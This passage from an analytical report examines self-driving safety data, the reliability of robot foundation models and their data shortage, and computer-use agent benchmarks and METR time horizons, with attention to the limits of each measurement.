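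*Rise of the machines* is a preprint, but its findings are consistent with peer-reviewed studies. In 2024, Waymo's researchers found that its cars had a 55 percent lower rate of police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. The insurer Swiss Re led another 2024 study, with Waymo's participation, that used insurance claims instead of police records. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims.

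All this evidence has limits:

- The comparisons exclude freeways, and the cities in Waymo's crash data get little snow.
- The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. A car can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.
- Nearly half of Waymo's cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate but not the overall crash rate.
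- Waymo doesn't have enough miles for a separate result on deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, 271 million miles would involve only about six fatal crashes, so a difference of two or three could easily be chance.

Crash rates also miss bad driving that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal while children are getting on or off. An earlier recall that year also involved common objects. It covered more than 1,200 Waymo cars that could run into chains and gates, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*.

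### Tesla's safety record

Tesla chose a cheaper design that relies on cameras, without lidar or Waymo's detailed maps. A large neural network, trained on recordings from customers' cars, turns the images into driving commands. In principle, this design lets the cars drive on any road. Karpathy, who used to lead that work at Tesla, told Patel that he considers it the more scalable strategy.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to watch for mistakes. By September 2026 it offered driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

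In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counted nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, or 18 per million miles. He compared this with a human rate of 2 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 5 including unreported ones. But Tesla must report some crashes that people wouldn't. If only 22 percent of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in Teoh and colleagues' sample, its rate would be about 4 per million, close to the human rate in that study. Tesla's true rate was probably higher than that, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025. So Tesla's rate could have been anywhere from about the same as the human rate to over four times as high, even with an employee on board to intervene.

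The total had reached 14 crashes by January 2026, two of them with minor injuries. Tesla's remote staff can take over the driving, unlike Waymo's. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes that happened while remote staff were driving. In one, the operator drove up a curb and into a metal fence. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of the company, says that operators had intervened five times, according to NHTSA's latest crash reports.

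Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of these happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver.

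The larger problem is that companies don't have to publish how far their driverless cars travel. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies release little or no mileage data. Tesla publishes safety figures for the system it sells to customers, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and claims it has far fewer major collisions than human drivers. But a person has to supervise that system, so its record doesn't show how well the car would drive alone. The same is true of the fatal crashes reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

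### The march of nines

Karpathy took a perfect ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014 and thought the technology was very close. The public driverless service in Phoenix opened in 2020, and in 2025 he still considered self-driving "not even near done". He explained the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. If one nine takes an amount of work W, reaching a failure rate of p takes

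W × log₁₀(1/p)

Raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent removes nine failures in every 100 attempts, while going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent takes just as much work and removes only nine in every 10,000. One reason is that rare failures are hard to find. A car has to drive ten times as far to encounter a problem that occurs once in a million miles as one that occurs once in 100,000. Each further nine of reliability can take the same amount of work only if the developer keeps adding cars or improving its simulations.

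A perfect demonstration is therefore very weak evidence of reliability. If a car completes one ten-mile ride without a mistake, statisticians can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it averages at most one mistake about every 3.3 miles.

Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability during his five years there, or about one every two years. This is an impression, and the number depends on whether one counts failures per mile, per trip or per decision. The rule is more useful for comparisons. For example, Waymo's injury rate differs from the human rate by only three quarters of a nine.

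A household robot needs fewer nines of reliability if its mistakes are cheap. By the earlier figures for the cost of a failure, a $10 mistake requires about one nine and a $10,000 mistake requires four. At Tesla's pace of improvement, a robot good enough to sweep floors would need another five to seven and a half years before a hospital could trust it with patients. The Hindustan Times article makes a similar point about robots in general, that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years.

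Homes are harder than roads in other ways. Fortune (2022) called a useful household robot perhaps an even more daunting problem than self-driving, because furniture and floors vary, cats and toddlers get in the way, and the robot must learn many tasks. A developer who had to build up reliability from scratch for each task would never finish.

Patel suggested to Karpathy that developers may not have to start again for each new task, because much of the work on cars went into basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models get from pretraining. Moving to a new task, he said, might now be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much pretraining provides, since language models still make plenty of mistakes, but he granted that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". METR, a research organization that measures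 AI progress, has found that Tesla's driving system improved more slowly than AI did on software tasks.

### Did driving need general intelligence?

Waymo's record seems to show that driving didn't require general intelligence. Its cars injure people much less often than human drivers do, but they can't cook or prepare a tax return. Driving would then be another case like chess. Waymo also used all the workarounds available to a robot maker: it mapped the streets in advance, limited where the cars go and kept people on call.

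Those workarounds are also the best argument against that reading. A licensed driver can rent a car in an unfamiliar country and drive it through snow with no map and nobody to call. Waymo hasn't shown that its cars can do this, and *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* argues that they aren't fully autonomous. Perhaps Waymo has solved a restricted form of driving, and driving without those restrictions does need general intelligence.

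The restrictions are loosening, however. Waymo has expanded from one city to 14. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the company announced that much new coverage within a week. Studies from 2017, 2024 and 2026 found crash rates 64, 55 and 68 percent below the human rate, so expansion hasn't obviously made the cars less safe. The Denver service, which opened in September, will have to deal with regular snow. There is strong evidence that ordinary city driving doesn't require AGI, but it is still an open question whether being able to drive anywhere does.

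Even if driving does require general competence, the pressure argument also predicts that work on self-driving cars will produce general intelligence. So far it hasn't, despite two decades of work and over $100 billion in spending. When Waymo wanted its cars to understand burning vehicles, it used a software model that Google had developed for other purposes.

The clearest evidence against the premise would be a specialized system, built without a general-purpose model, that matched human crash rates on unmapped roads, in any weather people drive in, with no remote help. The premise would gain support if requests for remote help per thousand miles stopped falling as Waymo expanded, and fell again only after engineers gave the cars a more general model. Waymo could test this now by running its software in simulation with and without the component trained using Gemini. Its public safety data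 include miles and crashes, but not requests for remote help.

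## Robot models since 2022 and the shortage of robot data

Waymo gave its cars general knowledge from Gemini, an idea Google's roboticists had already tried in a kitchen. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT, they released SayCan, which used a language model to plan a robot's work. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, a language model can work out that cleaning up a spill requires a rag and that a placemat is a poor substitute. But it cannot tell whether the robot can reach a rag from where it is standing.

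Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by multiplying two estimates. The robot had a fixed list of several hundred skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each skill, the software calculated

score = P(skill is a sensible next step | instruction) × P(skill will succeed | what the robot sees)

The first estimate came from the language model and the second from a network trained on the robot's attempts. Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink", and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. With no sponge in view, picking one up has perhaps a 2 percent chance of success, and looking for one has a 90 percent chance. Multiplying the two estimates gives scores of 0.01 and 0.36, so the robot goes to look. Once it has found the sponge, the estimated chance of picking it up rises, and "pick up the sponge"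 gets the higher score.

In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct series of skills for 84 percent of 101 instructions and carried out 74 percent successfully. With a weaker language model, the figures were 70 and 61 percent, so Google's better model improved the robot's performance without any new robot data. But the robot could only perform the skills on its list, and engineers had to train each one separately.

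### Movements as text

The next year, Google removed the list in *RT-2* (Zitkovich, Yu and colleagues, 2023). The team started with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text and had learned from a large body of web data. They trained it further on about 130,000 demonstrations, which people had recorded by operating 13 robots over 17 months. *RT-2* was the first system called a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

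RT-2 output its movements as text. The researchers divided the range of each kind of movement, such as left to right or the turn of the wrist, into 256 numbered steps. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimeters either way along one axis, each step is about 0.8 millimeters. The model output a string of eight numbers as it would output a sentence, and the robot's software turned them back into motion.

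Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded at roughly 62 percent of tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or rooms, compared with 32 percent for Google's previous model. It could also follow instructions that no demonstration had covered, such as moving a can to a picture of a particular celebrity. But its physical skills were still limited to those in the demonstrations, and the web data only helped it decide when to use them and on which objects.

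### Why size trades against speed

The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters and ran on four AI chips outside the robot. It could output only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many manual tasks.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, makes smaller and faster models. Its first, described by Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) in *π0*, has 3.3 billion parameters. A more recent one, π0.7, works as follows, according to Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*:

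1. A vision-language model with four billion parameters processes the instruction, the robot's joint angles and images from up to four cameras.
2. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses the result to produce a chunk of 50 successive movements all at once.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these movements while the model computes the next chunk from newer images.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. In training, the software mixes a recorded chunk of movements A with random noise ε to get τA + (1 − τ)ε, where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the real movements. To control the robot, the software starts with pure noise and turns it into a usable chunk by moving it in the predicted direction in five small steps. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, a simpler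 method that learned the average movement would knock the cup over, while flow matching produces a movement to one side or the other.

| | Largest RT-2 | π0 | π0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 55 billion | 3.3 billion | About 5 billion |
| Time per computation | 330 to 1,000 milliseconds | 73 milliseconds | 38 to 127 milliseconds |
| Movements per computation | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Chunks make the motion smooth, but they help less with surprises. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots make 50 movements a second, and π0.7 begins a new chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A glass that slides off a kitchen counter hits the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so it can land before the next chunk begins.

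Small models also hold less knowledge. Understanding Robots reports that the largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, compared with an estimated trillions for the best language models, and that the VLAs are worse at planning and at coping with new settings. Engineers work around this by running models at different speeds. For π0.7, a separate model with 14 billion parameters generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, such as a refrigerator with its door open. Each set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful chips, and the faster model keeps moving the robot in the meantime.

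### Results in 2025 and 2026

Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms and succeeded 80 percent of the time. The company had recorded a lot of folding on small, light robots but none on those arms. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas operators of the small robots had often approached it at an angle. Ten of the company's most experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperation, three times each and without practice, and succeeded 80.6 percent of the time.

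This comparison is only approximate. No whole number of successes in 30 trials gives 80.6 percent, although 25 out of 31 would. With so few trials, the operators' long-run success rate could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. The operators did somewhat better on a finer measure, the share of the task completed by the end, with 91 percent against 86.

Ai and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent for many tasks in the training data and between 60 and 80 percent for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They acknowledge that "new" is hard to define with so much data. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, π0.7 made a few false starts and did only part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence looked for what the robot could have learned this from, and its own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports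 that the closest matches were two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some data from a public collection.

Google DeepMind got its main result with Gemini Robotics, a VLA it released in March 2025. After further training on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task, the model averaged a 79 percent success rate on six long tasks, including folding an origami fox. It succeeded in every trial at packing a lunch box, which took over two minutes. A September 2025 version could write out its reasoning before moving.

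Generalist, co-founded by Pete Florence, who had worked on RT-2, aims for reliability on simple jobs. In April 2026 it announced that, with an hour of robot data for each task, its GEN-1 model succeeded 99 percent of the time on tasks where earlier models managed 64 percent. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) says that the robots packed blocks over 1,800 times "in a row" and folded boxes over 200 times. "In a row" probably means that nobody had to step in, not that every attempt succeeded, since at a 99 percent success rate the odds against 1,800 straight successes are about 70 million to one.

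In August 2026 the company released GEN-1.5, which can copy a task from a single demonstration. A person does the task with a pair of handheld grippers that record video and motion, and the 3-to-12-second recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The model then controls the robot without further training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 percent across ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper or taking money out of a wallet. After ten small training updates on five minutes of demonstrations, the average rose to 83 percent. The announcement doesn't give the number of trials per task.

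Skild, a robotics company in Pittsburgh, demonstrated a similar ability the same month. It is better known for robots that adapt to damage. In 2025 it showed a controller that kept robots walking after engineers locked a joint or removed part of a leg. The controller was trained in simulation on 100,000 different robot bodies. Demonstrations of this kind show that a robot can do a task, but not how often it succeeds.

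All of these figures come from the companies' own tests. Outsiders have tested some older models that Physical Intelligence made public and found weaker results. In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania ran a version of π0 on its own robot for more than 300 trials, and the model got about 42 percent of the way through a task on average. The gap is partly due to progress since π0 and partly to differences between the company's robots and outsiders' robots. More outside tests should follow, because Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other developers in October 2026.

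### The 100,000-year data gap

In August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data he knew of for training a general model amounted to about one year.

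The first number is easy to check for text. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. That is roughly 17 trillion tokens, close to the amount developers used to train large models at the time.

Goldberg joked that at the current rate a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. The rate has risen a lot since then. In November 2025 Generalist said that it had 270,000 hours of data on physical work, or about 31 years' worth, and was adding 10,000 hours a week, or nearly 60 years' worth per year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, but if the rate doubled every year it would take about 11.

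Paying operators to record more data could also close the gap. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which would cost $17.5 billion at $20 an hour, not counting the robots. That is less than a fifth of what companies have spent on self-driving cars.

But years may not be the right unit, because variety matters more than the total. At an average of 15 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are about 2,000 years of driving, and none of it would help a robot fold a towel. It also isn't known how much data robots need. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said they would need more data than language models do because physical skills are more complex. On the other hand, a robot that starts with a vision-language model doesn't have to learn from experience what a towel is, and a person learns to fold one with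 only a few years of total experience.

### Four ways to get more data

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Records the exact motor commands | An hour of data takes an hour of paid work |
| Simulation | Cheap and very fast | Inaccurate about contact and friction |
| Human video and wearable sensors | Cover real homes and workplaces | Record a person's movements, not a robot's |
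| Robots at work | Customers pay for the data | Requires robots that are already useful |

Teleoperation gives the best data per hour recorded. The Chinese company AgiBot opened a 3,000-square-meter "data factory" in 2024, where people operate robots in purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. A factory like this can produce many repetitions, but the variety of its data is limited to what the staff set up.

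Simulation works well for running and jumping, where the robot mostly touches a hard floor, but badly for hands, where an error of less than a millimeter can make a gripper drop a glass. Most developers now combine simulated data with other data. NVIDIA trained its GR00T N1.5 model for humanoids on a mixture of real, simulated and AI-generated recordings. In NVIDIA's test with two fruits on a table, the model picked the one it was told to 93 percent of the time. The previous version did so 47 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The test doesn't show how much the simulated data helped, because many things changed between the versions.

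Simulation also causes what Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, calls the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot can practice a backflip millions of times in simulation and then perform it well, but it repeats the routine without responding to its surroundings, so it falls over if an unexpected curb or a small child is in the way. Engineers can add random curbs to the simulation, much as OpenAI varied the size and weight of its simulated cube, but they have to think of each hazard first.

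In August 2026, a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra won a 100-meter race in Beijing in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, then hit a padded barrier because it couldn't stop. The winning time a year earlier had been 21.5 seconds. In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Candelon and Asséo (2026) explain the result by arguing that robots have nearly mastered balance but not the ability to react to what they see.

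Video of people is plentiful but imprecise. Goldberg put YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, which is probably far too low, since YouTube has reported uploads of more than 500 hours a minute, or about 30,000 years of video every year. His main objection, which doesn't depend on the total, is that flat video doesn't record exactly where each finger was in three dimensions or how hard it pressed, and computers can only roughly reconstruct the positions.

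Wearable sensors can record motion more precisely. According to the Hindustan Times, the San Francisco startup Asimov pays people to wear sensors at work and also runs a cleaning service. The first three hours of cleaning are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, because data from a new home is worth more to the company than data from a familiar one. Generalist's handheld grippers also give the person the same simple "hand" as the robot.

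The fourth source of data is robots already at work. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects this to become the largest source, bigger than the internet, and says that the cost of collecting the data is "basically negative" because customers pay for the work (in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*). There is some evidence that this data helps. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry for customers, missed grasps fell by 42 percent and people had to step in half as often.

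A robotics executive told the Hindustan Times that a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube gains video. Working nonstop, 10,000 robots would record 167 hours a minute, which is less than YouTube's figure unless one counts each robot's cameras separately. The fleet would still collect 10,000 years of data a year. The difficulty is selling 10,000 robots before they can do much. Goldberg recommends starting with narrow jobs and using conventional engineering for whatever the learned model can't yet do reliably. He has an interest in this advice, since he co-founded Ambi Robotics, which follows it with machines that sort packages. Ambi has collected 22 years of data in four years, but all of it is about packages.

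### Does dexterity need touch?

In his September 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity," Rodney Brooks argued that most of this data is the wrong kind. Humanoid companies are trying to teach hand skills through vision, he wrote, but people rely heavily on touch. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a woman lights a match in a few seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, even though she can still see the match and her muscles work normally.

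He also argued that the earlier successes of machine learning built on decades of engineering work on how to record, compress and transmit speech and pictures while keeping what matters to people. Nobody has done this for touch, so developers don't know what to record and have no large collection of touch data. Brooks acknowledged that a few researchers had begun, such as a group at MIT that built a device to record the movements of a person's fingers and what they touch. Like Goldberg, he has a stake in the question, because his company Robust.AI makes wheeled warehouse robots.

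The best reply is what robots have since done without touch. π0.7 receives camera images and joint angles, and it can peel vegetables, make espresso and turn a shirt the right way out. Its wrist cameras show some of what a person would feel, such as cloth slipping out of a gripper. Hausman points out that more than a decade ago, people operating robots remotely could get them to clean a whole house, though the operators felt little or nothing of what the robots touched. He concludes that robots lack intelligence, and that better hands would not fix this.

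But teleoperation also supports Brooks. Most adults could fold 30 shirts by hand without failing once, while Physical Intelligence's best operators failed at about a fifth of theirs. The operators had no sense of touch, but they also had clumsy grippers and an unfamiliar robot, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the failures. Still, a robot that learns from such demonstrations will have the same limits unless it improves through its own practice.

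So Brooks was too pessimistic about what cameras and simple grippers can do, but he may be right about tasks that depend on feeling things you can't see, such as finding a key in a pocket or threading a nut behind a pipe. Ludovic Righetti of New York University told the Hindustan Times that robot hands still can't match the sensitivity of human ones, which can find a grain of sand. Some companies evidently agree that touch matters. Figure, a humanoid maker in California, announced fingertip sensors two weeks after Brooks's essay and said they could detect a weight of three grams.

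### What people buy humanoids for

Humanoids have become much cheaper. The average price of one from Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. But the research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60 percent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research rather than ordinary work, according to the Hindustan Times. Buying robots for data collection is partly a bet that the recordings they produce will make later robots useful.

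Factories still buy mostly conventional machines. China alone installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, most of them for fixed, repetitive jobs. After visiting robot makers in Shenzhen and Beijing, Candelon and Asséo estimated that robots would handle parts on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves within five, and give general help at home within 10 to 15. The dates are later for places where a company has less control over the surroundings, such as homes. Asséo helps sell AgiBot's robots in Europe, so these estimates are unlikely to be too cautious.

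Physical Intelligence makes a similar choice. Hausman said the company had put robots into commercial use years earlier than it expected, but that homes might not be the best place to start because they require so much generalization and raise safety and privacy concerns.

### Language model or physical data?

Florence told Understanding Robots that for a couple of years he had worried that all of the generalization in robot models came from the language model and that robot data added only "this very thin layer". He said GEN-1.5 was "washing away" the concern.

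His best evidence is a robot that improvised with tools. Generalist fine-tuned the model on five minutes of demonstrations of brushing a block into a bowl. Given a dustpan instead of a brush, the robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, without any instruction in words. In a similar test, the demonstrations showed a block going into an open bowl. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, the robot removed the paper first. Generalist searched nearly 1.9 million recorded scenes and found nothing close to the dustpan maneuver. Robots that had learned to put one block in one bowl sometimes went beyond the task and began sorting blocks by color.

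These results are hard to attribute to text, because people rarely write down how to tilt a dustpan, but language training may still have helped. Generalist describes its models as trained "from the ground up on physical experience", whereas Understanding Robots says the company combines language-model training with physical data. The announcement doesn't compare GEN-1.5 with a version that had only one of the two. A general-purpose language model also removed a sheet of paper with a robot arm the next day, though far more slowly, so that task doesn't require physical training.

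In a 2023 experiment, most of a robot model's ability to generalize came from web pretraining. The RT-2 team trained models with five billion parameters on the same robot demonstrations, with and without web pretraining. In unfamiliar conditions, the pretrained model succeeded 44 percent of the time and the model trained from scratch 9 percent. A pretrained model with 55 billion parameters reached 63 percent.

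Ai and colleagues instead kept the language model the same and changed the robot data. They trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of the data and another without a random fifth, then tested both on short tasks that were new to them. The version without the most varied data did much worse, although both were trained on the same amount. So varied physical experience also helps robots generalize, even when their knowledge from the web is the same.

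The evidence is consistent with robots learning from web pretraining what a dustpan is and which fruit someone means, and learning from physical data how to grip and tilt things, including some they haven't handled before. The balance may be shifting toward physical data, because RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations were a small fraction of what Generalist now has. A model trained from scratch on Generalist's data might do far better than 9 percent.

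If it did, the pressure argument would gain its first real support from robotics, because general abilities would be coming from work on physical tasks instead of from models trained on internet data. So far, though, those abilities would be limited to handling objects. Nothing in GEN-1.5's results suggests that opening jars and wallets teaches a model to write a contract or find a mistake in a proof, and the robots that understand the widest range of instructions still rely on internet-trained models for that understanding.

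## Software agents since 2022

The pretrained language models that give robots most of their general knowledge also gave software agents what the World of Bits agents had lacked. A language model only produces text, so developers turned it into an agent by running it in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model a goal, a list of tools and the current state of the computer, such as a screenshot, the text of a web page or a list of files.
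2. The model writes out a plan and then a command, such as a line of code or the coordinates of a mouse click.
3. The harness carries out the command and adds the result, including any error message, to the model's input.
4. The model writes its next command in light of the result. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps.

The model's parameters don't change during this loop. If a program crashes, the error message usually points to the faulty line, and a model trained on thousands of discussions of similar errors can often correct it. In 2023 people ran GPT-4 in such loops with open-source harnesses like AutoGPT, but the agents often got stuck repeating the same few steps.

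Developers have since trained the models on the loop, using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. The program can run hidden tests on code, compare a calculation with a known answer, or look for a booking in a database.

### Why reinforcement learning now worked

In the earlier example of booking a flight, an agent choosing at random almost never got all ten steps right. Suppose a pretrained model chooses correctly 80 percent of the time at each step, because it learned roughly what a departure date is during pretraining. It would book the flight in about 11 percent of attempts (0.8¹⁰) and have an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

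If two of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward b is 0.125, so R − b is 0.875 for each success and −0.125 for each failure. The update therefore makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If training raises the accuracy of each step from 80 to 95 percent, the agent will complete the booking 60 percent of the time.

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy called the field's years of training agents on games a "misstep". He described pretraining as "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for whatever lets a newborn zebra run within minutes. Brooks had expected AI researchers to work up from movement and perception, as evolution did, but pretraining let them start from what people had written.

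### Operating a computer

Early software agents did much worse than people on computer tasks. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14 percent of the tasks in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, while people completed 78 percent. OSWorld followed in 2024 with 369 tasks on real operating systems. People completed 72 percent of them and the best model completed 12 percent. According to Epoch AI, the OSWorld tasks were short, taking people a median of about 112 seconds, and the best systems completed a little over 40 percent of them in 2025.

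By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 percent on a corrected version of the test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) argues that such scores overstate progress because the test's tasks rarely involve more than one or two applications. Its 108 replacement tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It follows a tutorial, finds the correct amount in messy receipts, traces the order through email and bank records, and looks up employee details in an old report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another program.

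Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The full-completion score counts only tasks with every checkpoint correct, while the partial score gives credit for each. The difference is very large:

| Model | Test | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OSWorld 2.0 | About 13% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld 2.0 | — | 65.7% (probably partial) |
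| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0 | — | 72.6% (probably partial) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | — | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | — | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | — | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | — | 89.3% |

The OSWorld 2.0 scores for Astra and Sol come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026. They probably include partial credit, since GPT-5.5 had completed only about 13 percent of tasks a few months earlier. OpenAI also estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. The OSWorld 2.1 scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, which Anthropic published with that model in November.

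A partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finishes. Opus 4.8 earned an average of about 43 percent of the credit on tasks it failed to complete. If the same were true of Fable 5.2, a partial score of 89.3 percent would mean that it completed 81 percent of tasks. If its unfinished tasks earned an average of 75 percent of the credit, it would have completed only 57 percent. The difference would matter a great deal to an employer who has to find and fix the remaining mistakes.

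In the June tests, the agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They seldom failed at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. The harness can also affect the result. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets its agent run text commands as well as click, which most of the benchmark's main baselines don't do.

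Scores are lower on some other tests of office work. Agents' Last Exam has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), and Astra scored 59.3 percent on it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 and reported a partial score 5.2 points above Astra's and 5.5 above Fable 5.2's. The comparison with Fable is uneven because Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

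Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable 5.2 at 51.4 percent and Astra at 41.4 percent, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results,

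P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart in 2025. It also estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too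 few tasks that long.

A 16-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. By the formula, the same model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about five minutes. The 3.2-hour figure agrees with METR's finding that 80 percent horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50 percent horizons. The five-minute figure is only a rough guide because it extends the curve much further, but it suggests that software agents will also have to gain reliability one nine at a time, from 90 percent to 99 percent and beyond.

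METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work. The horizon is based on how long the tasks took people with little background on them, like a new hire or an outside contractor. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and models do worse on messier tasks.

### Driving on the same scale

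METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied its method to other kinds of work. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been one reason, since they were involved in more than 75 percent of the failures sampled in the OSWorld paper. The later rise in OSWorld scores is consistent with METR's trend.

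METR also included Tesla's supervised driving system, using owners' reports of how far the cars went before the driver took over and converting the distances into minutes. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, a car has a 50 percent chance of driving k × ln 2 minutes without a takeover. An average of 60 minutes between takeovers therefore gives a horizon of about 42 minutes.

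METR found that this horizon doubled about every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years, compared with 13 months for a horizon that doubles every four months. Karpathy's impression was that Tesla improved much faster than METR found, gaining a nine every two years.

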